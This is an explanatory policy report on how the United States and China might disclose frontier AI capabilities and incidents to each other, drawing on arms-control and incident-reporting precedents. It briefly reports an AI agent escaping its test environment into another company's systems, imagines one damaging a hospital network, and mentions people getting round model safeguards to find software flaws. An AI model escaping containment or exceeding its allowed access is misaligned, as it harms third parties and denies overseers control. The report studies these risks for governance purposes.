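# Disclosure of frontier AI capabilities and incidents between rival states

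## What rival states do not know about each other's AI

Disclosure between rival states means giving a competing government information about one's own most advanced AI systems. The idea comes from arms control. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged data on their weapons and warned each other of certain activities, because each feared what it could not see. Today the question arises mainly between the United States and China, whose companies lead AI development. Neither government knows for certain how capable the other's best systems are. In September 2026, after talks with a Chinese delegation in New York, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said it was very important that the two leading AI powers become less opaque to each other (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*).

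This section concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. Unreleased models are included because the model that a rival has most reason to worry about may be running only inside the developer's own offices. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions in biology and help plan research, unlike a system built for a single task such as reading X-rays. Developers are the companies or laboratories that train frontier models, and include the American-owned Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the Chinese DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai.

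Three kinds of information are at issue:

- **Capabilities:** what a model can do, above all in fields where skill can cause great harm, such as hacking, biological weapons and AI research itself.
- **Incidents:** what has gone wrong, or nearly gone wrong. An AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks on its own) may get out of its test environment, thieves may copy a model, or criminals may find a way round its safeguards.
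- **Development plans:** what a developer means to train next, with how much computing power, and what it will use the result for.

All three are harder to observe from outside than a missile force. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) says that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", and that existing assessments of what AI can do are imprecise and often off target. A satellite can photograph a data center, but an analyst can learn little from the photograph about the model running inside.

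### How missing information does harm

A government that does not know how advanced a rival's AI is may plan for the worst. If its officials believe that the rival is close to a model that surpasses humans at most intellectual work, they might fear, as *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) describes, that the rival will gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to destroy their country's sovereignty. They might then accept even a risk of nuclear escalation to stop the rival in time, whether or not their belief is correct. A government may also underestimate its rival, and Rendall and colleagues warn that two states might go to war with each believing that it has a good chance of winning.

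A state may also not know whether an incident involving a rival's AI was an accident. Suppose an AI agent under test at an American company escapes and damages a hospital network in China. Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American addresses and would have little time to work out whether anyone had ordered it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University in Beijing explains in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that where trust is low, a government may mistake an erroneous warning or an unintended cyber action for deliberate hostility and retaliate.

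One side may also fail to learn of a danger that the other has already found. Airlines and hospitals share reports of near misses to avoid this problem. Xiao points to a 2026 case in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and a Chinese model from Z.ai helped contain it. The defenders could use that model because Z.ai had made it openly available. If they had instead needed an unpublished Chinese finding about how such agents escape, nobody on the American side would have known to ask for it.

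More information does not always make states safer. Better sensors, for example, could leave missile submarines with nowhere to hide, and they would then lose some of their value as a deterrent. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie et al., 2023) raises this example but concludes that access to accurate information generally favors stability.

### Why rivals do not simply tell each other

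The standard account of why sensible governments don't share facts with their rivals, even when ignorance is dangerous, comes from the political scientist James Fearon. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he argued that because war harms both sides, there should always be a settlement that both would prefer to fighting. He then asked what stops rational leaders from finding it.

His example has two states dividing $100. If they fight, the winner takes everything and each side pays $20. If both put their chances of winning at even, each expects $30 from a war (half of $100, less the $20 cost), so both would do better with any split that gives each more than $30. If each is certain of victory, each expects $80, and no split can give both that much. More generally, suppose one state puts its chance of winning at *p* and the other puts its own at *r*. The first will accept no less than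 100*p* − 20 dollars and the second no less than 100*r* − 20. The range of splits that meet both demands shrinks as the states overrate their chances more, and no such split exists once *p* + *r* exceeds 1.4.

Fearon argued that fully rational leaders with the same facts should reach the same estimate. If their estimates conflict, each must have what he called private information, such as the quality of its troops or its plan of attack. Both sides would gain by sharing it, but each also wants a good bargain, so it has reasons to misstate what it knows. A state may exaggerate its strength to deter a challenge or win concessions, or hide its strength if showing it would help the enemy prepare.

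These incentives make mere statements uninformative. If state A demanded less whenever state B announced that it was strong, B would announce this whether it was strong or weak. A knows this, so it would learn nothing from the announcement. In Fearon's model, A makes the same demand whatever B says, and the risk of war does not change.

His example is Japan and Russia in 1904. Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly beat Japan and refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria. The Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence about Russian weaknesses, and it knew how far a decade of reform had improved its own army. If the Russians had known all this, they might have settled. But they had no reason to believe Japan if it simply announced how good its forces were, and explaining convincingly how it planned to win would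 have made winning harder.

Both obstacles apply to AI. A government might hint at a stronger model than it has to gain leverage in trade talks, or conceal a strong one for fear of sabotage. The surest way to prove that a model could break into a rival's networks would be to reveal the vulnerability it would exploit, which the rival would then fix.

Fearon allowed that a state can learn from a rival's announcement if making it involves a sacrifice or risk that a weaker or less determined state would not accept. States can make their announcements credible by mobilizing troops, signing alliances or staking their leaders' reputations at home, although some of these steps bring their own risk of war. Repeated dealings can also help when a state has a reputation for honesty to lose. A report that a company must file under threat of a penalty gains a little credibility in the same way, because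 a lie could cost the company money. But the company's own government controls the penalty, so a suspicious rival will still have reason to doubt the report.

Fearon's argument has limits when applied to AI. He set aside the case in which analysts with the same facts disagree because the world is complicated, because he considered this a failure of reasoning rather than of information. With frontier models, such disagreement may be normal. Developers themselves often discover what a model can do only after training it and testing it at length, as Shoker and colleagues observe. Washington and Beijing could read the same test results and still reach different estimates.

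Disclosure is also limited because private information is only one of Fearon's two main causes of war. The second is the commitment problem, in which both sides may know everything and still be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. He compares it to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. If attacking first raises a state's chance of victory by more than the two sides' combined costs of war (measured as shares of what is at stake), no peaceful division will hold by itself. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both causes to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and finds the commitment problem more important. A state about to fall permanently behind has a motive to strike early, and an accurate account of its rival's progress could strengthen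 that motive. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, published by the research organization RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, also debates whether the greater danger lies in the uncertain period before human-level AI or in the race itself. Disclosure has most to offer if the greater danger is the uncertainty.

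### Openness, limits and the words for them

States have long had a tool for the informational half of the problem. A confidence-building measure is a step, usually voluntary, that lowers the risk of conflict through openness or contact and sets no limit on what a state may possess. The hotline that Washington and Moscow agreed on in June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, is the classic case: it took no missile away from anyone. An arms-control limit, by contrast, is a promise to forgo something, such as a type of weapon or any warheads above a certain number. (Many arms-control treaties contain both, with data exchanges and inspections to show that the parties are respecting the limits.)

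*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes both confidence-building measures and a limit. To build confidence, the United States and China would first open secure channels and exchange information on the purpose and capabilities of their systems, so that neither mistakes rapid progress for preparation to attack. The limit, a ban on training models above a set threshold, would come later. A government can accept the openness while rejecting the ban, so confidence-building is the more attractive place to start for rivals that both intend to keep developing AI.

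*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes three similar terms. Information sharing is the continuing exchange of safety-relevant knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. It runs in several directions and depends on trust. Incident reporting is a developer's formal report of a qualifying event to a public authority, usually required by law. It runs one way and begins with a trigger, the condition that makes an event reportable. Incident response is the work of containing the damage. A fourth term, notification, means a message from one government to another that an event has happened or is about to happen.

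In the example of the escaped agent, engineers at the company shut it down, which is response. They tell colleagues at other companies how it got out, which is sharing. The company files an account with its regulator, which is reporting. If the government then warns its counterpart abroad, that is notification. It might use the channel for AI incidents that China and the US agreed to set up in September 2026, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (ABC News, 2026). Any of these steps can happen without the others.

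The information that AI companies share through the Frontier Model Forum does not currently reach rival states. The Forum's members signed an agreement in March 2025 to tell one another about weaknesses in their models, threats against them and "capabilities of concern", such as skill in cyberattacks. None of the six companies in the pilot (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) is Chinese, and in May 2026 the Forum was still exploring what it might share with governments. In slides prepared that month for a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, the Forum said that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting and warned that companies will share less if doing so exposes them to reporting duties. If so, they would presumably be even more guarded if their reports might be passed on to Beijing or Washington.

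### From military AI to frontier models

The case for confidence-building in AI began with weapons. In *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Horowitz, Kahn and Mahoney proposed Cold War confidence-building measures as a model for managing the risks of military AI. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre developed the idea in *AI and International Stability* (2021), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They worried that governments would find it harder to judge one another's strength as military power moved into software, although they allowed that AI used for intelligence work might have the opposite effect. They also noted that if an autonomous weapon opened fire in a disputed area, the other side might not know whether the attack was a signal or a malfunction.

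Horowitz and Scharre proposed measures suited to armed forces. Militaries could talk directly about the autonomous systems they deploy, mark those systems to show how autonomous they are, keep them out of certain areas and publicly commit to thorough testing. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged that border agreements between India and China had failed to prevent the clashes of 2020, though the agreements had probably kept the death toll down. They also noted that confidence-building in cyberspace had made little progress because the major powers did not clearly share an interest in it.

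By 2023 attention had moved to the general-purpose models that companies were building. OpenAI's geopolitics team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab held a workshop on them, with participants from Anthropic, Microsoft and several research institutes. The measures listed in Shoker and colleagues include crisis hotlines, incident sharing, joint exercises, labels for AI-generated content, exchanges of datasets and tests, and system cards, in which developers describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The participants hoped that rivals could cooperate on safety while keeping research on performance to themselves. That works for some things, such as methods for labeling AI-made images, but less well for capabilities, because a test showing that a model can find flaws in critical software is both a safety warning and a measure of offensive strength.

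The workshop's participants could not say which events should count as incidents, why a state or company would join a scheme for sharing them, or how anyone would ensure accurate reports without exposing trade secrets and users' data. They recognized that outsiders have trouble checking a system card and that adversaries may have reasons to exaggerate or under-report what their models can do, which is the problem Fearon described. More recent proposals go further. *The Closing Window* (2026), for example, suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major AI data centers are and give updates on the capabilities of their internal models, so that each can judge whether the other is nearing something catastrophically dangerous.

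### The facts belong to companies

Such an exchange assumes that a government has the facts to give. That was a safe assumption for nuclear weapons, because governments led their development. Private companies are driving AI, a contrast that *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) takes from Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. In Fearon's example, Japan knew the state of its own army. A president or party secretary today may not know what the country's best model can do, or whether a model recently escaped from a test. Xiao calls this the "expertise-authority gap": in both countries, much of the knowledge sits in companies, universities and specialist groups, while the state has the authority to manage a crisis.

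Information about a state's AI therefore has to pass from the developer to its government and then from the government to the rival state, and either step can fail. A developer may keep quiet to protect its secrets from competitors or to avoid liability, or it may exaggerate what a model can do to impress customers. Its government may then withhold or distort what it receives, for the reasons Fearon gave. Even a government that sincerely wants to reassure its rival must first get the facts from a company, and it can vouch for them only as far as it can check them.

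## What arms-control transparency supplies

Arms-control transparency consists of the data exchanges, notifications, inspections and observation through which rival states learn about each other's weapons. Governments have built similar reporting systems for nuclear accidents and disease outbreaks, which begin in one country and may spread to others. AI disclosure would have to cover both capabilities, as arms control does, and incidents, as these reporting systems do. Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons are common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw on the analogy and finds it useful even where the two technologies differ, because understanding why a nuclear arrangement would fail for AI is also instructive.

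### Counting warheads under New START

The fullest recent example is the New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, or New START, which Presidents Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010. From February 2018, it limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and heavy bombers.

The two governments first had to agree on what to count. According to the US Department of State's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), a missile counts as one warhead for each reentry vehicle it has, the cone that carries a warhead back through the atmosphere. A heavy bomber counts as one warhead. The bomber rule is unrealistic because one aircraft can carry many weapons, but both sides could apply it and get the same total.

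Each government then sent the other a database of its nuclear forces every March and September, with the number of deployed warheads in total, on land-based missiles, on submarine-launched missiles and at each base open to inspection. Between exchanges, it had to notify the other side when a missile moved or went in or out of service. These messages passed between the two countries' Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, government offices that exist for the purpose. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, a number that appeared in the notices, so American officials could tell which Russian missile had moved and inspectors could later look for that number on the missile itself. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* says that, for missiles in storage, the identifiers reduced concerns about hidden stocks.

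Each side could carry out up to 18 inspections a year. Ten of these, called Type One, took place at bases with deployed weapons, and the other eight dealt with weapons that were not deployed. When inspectors reached a missile base, their hosts told them how many reentry vehicles each missile there carried. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted for themselves. The hosts could put covers over the reentry vehicles, which hid their design but still let the inspectors count them.

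Inspecting ten missiles a year in a force of hundreds can expose large-scale cheating but will probably miss a little. Suppose Russia had misstated the count on one missile in ten. If American inspectors chose at random, the chance that all ten checks would miss the false counts is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 percent. The inspectors would have about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one false count within a year, and about 96 percent within three years. If Russia had misstated the count on only one missile in a hundred, their chance within a year would be about 10 percent. The State Department also thought that the risk of being caught discouraged false declarations.

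Both sides used the system heavily. The State Department's 2012 *New START Treaty Implementation Update* records that each country carried out all 18 of its inspections in 2011 and that the two had exchanged over 2,300 notifications. By early 2023 the department had counted 328 inspections and more than 25,000 notifications.

### What remained after the suspension

Inspections stopped in early 2020 with the Covid-19 pandemic and never resumed. In August 2022 Russia refused an American inspection. On 28 February 2023 it told Washington that it was suspending the treaty, and it stopped sending data and notifications the same day, though it promised to keep to the limits. The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) explains how the United States responded. It stopped sending its own data in March. In June it also stopped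 sending measurements from missile test flights and treaty notifications, and it revoked Russian inspectors' visas. American officials described these steps as reversible and hoped they would persuade Russia to return to compliance, but Russia did not.

The next two years gave rare evidence of how useful the exchanges had been. In January 2025 the US Department of State told Congress it had high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024. But it could not certify that Russia had stayed within the limit of 1,550 warheads, and thought Russia might have exceeded it by a small number for part of the year. Satellites and other intelligence could still rule out a large build-up, but could not show how many warheads a missile carried. The department acknowledged that even full data and inspections would have left some uncertainty about the exact number.

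New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's limits for one more year, but without verification, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but Liang (2026) reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* that his government let the treaty lapse without responding to the offer. Twelve days after the treaty expired, Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said he knew of no informal agreement to respect the limits, according to RFE/RL's *New START*.

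Nothing has replaced New START. On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps toward limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). China never belonged to the treaty. It last met formally with the United States on nuclear arms control in November 2023, and it declined a second meeting because of American arms transfers to Taiwan. The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, have therefore never exchanged data of this kind.

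### Notice before a missile launch

A simpler arrangement is older than New START and did not depend on it. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching any intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. The notice gives the planned date, launch area and impact area, so that neither side mistakes a test for an attack. A launch is easy to define, and both countries have satellites that detect the heat of a rocket's engines, so a missing notice would soon become obvious. In June 2023 the US Department of State was still sending Russia these notices, along with notices of major exercises under a 1989 agreement, while withholding those that New START required. These notices reveal much less than a warhead count does, which may be why they continued.

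A notice also has to reach the people who watch the radar. In January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket to study the northern lights. Norway had informed Russia weeks earlier, but nobody passed the message to the radar crews, who thought the rocket might be a missile launched from a submarine. Russian officers activated President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase before they realized the rocket was heading out to sea.

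Russia has resisted efforts to widen the practice. In August 2026, 41 states including the United States, Britain, France and Japan called for advance notice of all long-range missile and space launches, according to Vedomosti's *Более 40 стран призвали заранее уведомлять о пусках баллистических ракет* (2026). Ten days later, the Russian Foreign Ministry called the idea of a day's notice unrealistic and muddled, Lenta.ru reported in *Стала известна реакция России на предложение США сообщать о запусках ракет* (2026). The Soviet Union had agreed in 1988 to give a day's notice of its missile launches, but only to the United States and not for space rockets.

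### Biological weapons: yearly reports that nobody verifies

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and has 189 parties, bans biological weapons but does not provide for inspectors. In 1986 the parties agreed to send each other yearly reports instead, called confidence-building measures. The BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025) lists what the reports cover, including research laboratories, biological defense programs, disease outbreaks, past weapons programs and vaccine factories. By 15 April, each government sends its forms for the previous calendar year to the unit, a small office in Geneva, which makes them available to the other parties.

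Participation is rising. The unit received a record 113 reports in 2024, from about 60 percent of the parties. By 12 September 2025 it had 108 for that year. According to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *The Sixth Session of the Working Group* (2025), the unit's head told a meeting in August 2025 that 35 parties had never sent a report, down from 62 in 2020, and that 65 percent of that year's reports were open only to other governments. He reminded the delegates that the reports could not replace verification.

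Few officials seem to read the reports. The unit surveyed about 60 officials who handle the convention in their countries. Only 7 percent said they regularly looked at other countries' reports, and 29 percent said they never did. The sample was small, and because it was drawn from people at a workshop on the convention, the true share of regular readers may be even lower. In *BWC Confidence-Building Measures*, Shearer, Potter and colleagues list the lack of analysis among the reasons the reports have been of limited use, along with low participation, restricted access and doubts about the reports' completeness and accuracy.

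A government can also file reports while breaking the treaty. The Soviet Union filed them from 1987 but left out its offensive program, the largest in history. Britain and the United States learned its scale in 1989 from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik. The reports had given them nothing they could test. Richard Guthrie writes in *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (CBW Events, 2025) that most observers agree the reports contain too little detail to show whether a state is complying.

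A party to the Biological Weapons Convention that suspects another of violating it can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but the states most likely to face such a complaint from a rival include permanent members with a veto. Negotiators spent much of the 1990s on a protocol to add inspections, but the talks collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, partly to protect its biodefense and commercial secrets. A new working group must finish its report in December 2026, and the report requires consensus. According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), most delegations broadly supported the group's draft in August, while Iran and Russia had raised objections.

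As with AI, much of the information is held outside the government. The unit's head said that in many countries the official who compiles the report has no legal power to demand information from the laboratories and agencies that hold it. CBW Events adds that compiling the report helps a government check that it knows what is going on under its own jurisdiction, even if no other state reads it.

### Nuclear accidents after Chernobyl

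Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986. Two days later, radiation alarms went off at Forsmark, a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 kilometers away, and Swedish officials began asking Moscow what had happened. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until that evening. Within five months governments had drawn up the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, and China, the Soviet Union and the United States all signed it.

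The convention requires a government to report an accident that meets three conditions. The accident must involve a reactor or another listed activity, such as handling nuclear fuel or waste. It must have released radioactive material or be likely to. The release must also have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The government must then notify the countries at risk "forthwith", directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear body, though the convention sets no deadline in hours.

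Its fifth article lists what a government must tell the others, as far as it has the information:

- the time, place and nature of the accident, and the facility involved;
- the assumed or known cause, and how the accident is likely to develop;
- the nature, quantity and height of the release;
- the weather and water conditions that will determine where it goes;
- the results of radiation monitoring, the protective measures taken outside the site, and how the release is likely to behave over time.

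The government must send updates as the situation changes and answer reasonable questions from affected states. This information would help a neighboring state decide whether to keep children indoors or stop milk sales, and providing it requires few details of how the reactor works.

The convention covers reactors wherever they are, including on warships, but lets each state decide whether to report accidents involving nuclear weapons. The five recognized nuclear powers have said they would report those accidents too.

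The weak point is that the state that has the accident is the first to judge whether it is significant. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that does not occur in nature. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at its Mayak plant, but Russia denied any accident there and no government accepted responsibility. The levels in Europe posed no danger to health, so Russia could have argued that it had no duty to notify anyone even if the source was Mayak. Although other countries had detected the release, nobody could make Russia explain it.

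### Disease outbreaks and the 24-hour rule

The International Health Regulations bind 196 parties, including China and the United States. Until 2005 they required governments to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever. When a new disease, SARS, appeared in southern China in late 2002, the regulations did not oblige China to report it, and Chinese officials played it down for months. Governments revised the regulations in 2005 to also cover diseases that nobody had yet identified.

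The new version requires governments to report even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by the wild virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS. For anything else, officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could spread across borders, and whether it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to any two is yes, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of making the assessment. The WHO then tells other governments what they need to know.

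The WHO may also follow up rumors, press reports and information from other countries. It can ask the government concerned to confirm them, and that government has 24 hours to give at least a first reply. At the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, on 31 December 2019, the WHO's office in China picked up a public notice from the Wuhan health authorities about cases of pneumonia, before China had reported them to the WHO. The WHO asked Beijing for information the next day and received it on 3 January, after the 24-hour deadline.

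The regulations provide no penalty for a late or false report, and an honest report can harm the country that makes it. In November 2021 South African scientists identified the Omicron variant of the Covid virus, and their government reported it promptly. Within days, dozens of countries banned flights from southern Africa. A health ministry that remembered this might wait for more evidence before its next report. The system also depends on the WHO as a go-between, and the United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the organization.

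### Nuclear operators across the Cold War divide

Governments do the reporting in these systems, but the companies and state enterprises that run nuclear power stations built a reporting system of their own. After Chernobyl, operators from East and West concluded that a serious accident anywhere would threaten them all, and in May 1989 they met in Moscow to found the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO). It set up regional centers in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo.

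Members report faults and near misses to the association, which passes the reports on to other members. Teams of engineers from other operators also visit each plant, watch the staff at work and tell the managers what they find. These reviews are confidential so that operators will speak frankly. By the end of 2009 every commercial nuclear plant in the world had hosted at least one, and after the Fukushima disaster of 2011 the association decided to review each plant every four years.

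Confidentiality can keep safety problems from the public. TEPCO, a Japanese member of WANO, falsified inspection records at its reactors for years. The public learned of it in 2002 because an inspector who had worked for a contractor told the Japanese authorities. Still, WANO shows that operators in rival countries can share safety information directly. Safety knowledge about power reactors is easier to share than some other kinds. Jeffrey Ding's work on American nuclear assistance to the Soviet Union, Russia and China, which Hatz summarizes, suggests that transferring more complex safety technologies requires more trust, because each side risks exposing something sensitive.

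### Does openness reduce conflict?

The political scientist Dan Lindley examined this question in *Promoting Peace with Information* (2007). He looked at the Concert of Europe, the system of meetings by which the great powers managed their disputes after Napoleon's defeat, and at UN peacekeeping missions in Cyprus, the Golan Heights, Namibia and Cambodia. He found that UN monitors in buffer zones had surprising difficulty making rivals better informed. On the Golan Heights, for example, Israel and Syria already watched each other closely, so UN observers could add little. The missions in Namibia and Cambodia did better. They helped run elections among people who had little reliable information, and could disprove dangerous rumors.

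Openness can also make a crisis worse. In *The Surprising Logic of Transparency* (1999), Bernard Finel and Kristin Lord argued that when a state's politics are open to outside view, foreign governments may struggle to find the important signals among its many public statements, and the press tends to give threats more attention than quiet offers of compromise. They studied open political debate rather than formal data exchange. These problems should be smaller when one government office sends another a schedule of agreed figures, but they might be considerable for a rival reading dozens of AI companies' announcements.

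Neither work tests whether a treaty such as New START prevented a war. That would be hard to test, because the easing of tension that allows a treaty may also keep the peace. Lindley's cases suggest that information helps most where rivals know little about each other and have a trustworthy source. Rivals do know little about each other's frontier AI, but a trustworthy source is harder to find.

### Five tests for a disclosure

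The record of these systems suggests five questions to ask of any disclosure between rivals:

1. **Is there an agreed thing to count or event to define?** American and Russian officials could both count reentry vehicles. Russia could dispute whether a puff of ruthenium was "significant".
2. **Do reports come by rule and not by choice?** If a state reports only when it wishes, its silence tells a rival nothing. Under New START, a missing data update was itself news.
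3. **Do they reach the rival?** The Norwegian notice reached Moscow but not the radar crews, and many biological reports seem to go unread.
4. **Can the rival check them?** As Fearon argued, a rival will discount a statement that would sound the same whether or not it was true. Inspectors, satellites and radiation monitors give it something else to go on.
5. **Does silence or falsehood have a consequence?** The consequence may be a penalty, public exposure or the loss of the other side's information.

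The table applies them to each system. For New START it describes the years in which inspections took place.

| System | Agreed count or event | By rule | Reaches the rival | Rival can check | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New START | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: exposure, loss of the other side's data |
| 1988 launch notices | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by satellite | Partly: exposure, risk of a false alarm |
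| Biological Weapons Convention reports | Partly | Partly: expected, but many states send none | Yes, though few read them | No | No |
| Early Notification Convention | Partly: "significance" is a judgment | Yes | Yes | Partly: radiation monitors | Little beyond exposure |
| International Health Regulations | Yes for four diseases, otherwise a judgment | Yes | Yes, through the WHO | Partly: outside reports | Little, and honesty can be costly |
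| WANO | Partly | For members | Operators only | Partly: visits by other operators | Pressure from other members |

No system fully passes the fifth test. Even under New START, when Russia withheld information, the United States could punish it only by withholding its own, which deprived Russia of information but did not restore what the United States had lost. The systems that pass the fourth test deal with large physical objects that a rival can see from space or visit, but a model's abilities can't be observed in these ways.

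A government must also learn the facts before it can report them. The International Health Regulations therefore require each country to build a chain of reporting from local clinics to a national office that the WHO can reach at any hour. A government that wanted to tell a rival about frontier AI would need a similar chain, starting with the developers.

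## What developers disclose about capabilities

Developers run tests called capability evaluations to find out what a model can do, and they publish some of the results in system cards. They may also let their own government test a model before release. A rival government sees only what neither the developer nor the home government has chosen to withhold.

### From a test to a foreign reader

Suppose that engineers at an American company test an unreleased model on a copy of a corporate network, and it takes over the network in six of ten attempts. The engineers have a record of every command the model issued, the tools they gave it, the flaws it exploited, and the time and money each attempt took. If they doubt the result, they can change the test and run it again.

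The company then gives access to the model to government testers, who can run secret tests the company does not have, perhaps based on real attacks. But the testers have the model for only a few weeks, and they know less than the company's engineers about its earlier versions and tests that went wrong. Their findings normally stay between the government and the company.

When the company releases the model, it publishes a system card, which may cover the network test in one bar of a chart and a paragraph of text. The company leaves out the commands and the flaws because criminals could copy them, and says little about how it trained the model because competitors could copy its methods. It may also have added safeguards that stop ordinary customers from using the model for hacking, in which case the result of six out of ten applies to a version they cannot buy.

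An analyst in Beijing who reads the model card learns that the new model is better at breaking into networks than the last one, but not how well defended the test network was, whether better tools would raise the number of successes from six to nine, or what the company is training now. If the company had kept the model for its own use, it might not have published a card.

### What a system card reveals

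Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes one model under two names. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos has a different level of safeguards. A rival's analyst therefore learns that the model has abilities that are blocked in the public version.

The card that Anthropic published in June for the previous version, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, runs to 319 pages, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. But *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. A rival would want these facts to estimate what the model cost and how soon its own companies could build one like it. Anthropic also announced some results without publishing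 the evidence for them. It wrote in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, that Mythos 5 had trained a scientific model that outperformed one recently published in the journal *Science* and was 100 times smaller, and it promised to publish the details in the coming months.

A card can also change after its release. Anthropic added a list of corrections to its June *System Card* (2026) two days after publishing it. Several charts had labeled results from Fable, the public model, as results from Mythos, the restricted one. A foreign analyst who had saved the first version would have credited Mythos with Fable's scores. Under New START, each government notified the other directly of such changes, but a company doesn't have to notify a foreign government when it corrects a public document.

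Cards are long, and much of their content repeats. The LessWrong post *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by a commentator who reviews cards regularly, skips the parts that had changed little since earlier models. An intelligence service would probably compare the versions line by line, since a new or missing test may show what the developer has begun to worry about.

A rival state could also use the model itself. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that a Chinese-speaking group, including two people it identified as undergraduates at a university in Hunan, had used Claude to search for software vulnerabilities and had found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). If students can run such a program, a state agency can too. The agency would learn things that no model card contains, but only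 about the versions it can access.

### Why a capability is harder to state than a warhead count

Two testers may get different scores for the same model because the score depends on how they run the test, whereas two inspectors counting the reentry vehicles on the same Russian missile would get the same number.

A model's chance of success depends heavily on how much effort goes into the task. If a card reports that a model breaks into a well-defended server in 5 percent of attempts, an attacker who makes sixty independent attempts has about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The tools a tester provides and the time a model has to think also affect the score, though more is not always better. In June, Anthropic also corrected a result for Vending-Bench, in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Fable 5 had done best at "high" effort, not at "max" effort as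 the card had first stated.

Comparisons between countries also depend on the choice of test, and an official could use the available figures to argue either that China had caught up or that it was most of a year behind. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, a newsletter article from May 2026, collected several estimates of the American lead. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults, the best American models scored 79.2 percent and the best Chinese models 78.8 percent. On LMArena, where people choose between two anonymous answers, the American lead was 27.7 points, which means people would prefer the American answer about 54 percent of the time. For expert-level tasks, the lead was 46.3 points, or about 57 percent. A US government evaluation reportedly put DeepSeek V4 about eight months behind the leading American models,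 and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought that Chinese developers might be six to twelve months behind his company's best.

Tests also become less informative once models can solve them. On 1 December 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published a warning titled *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test that the UK's AI Security Institute had built, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). The result shows that both models are dangerous, but not which is stronger or how much harder a network either could defeat.

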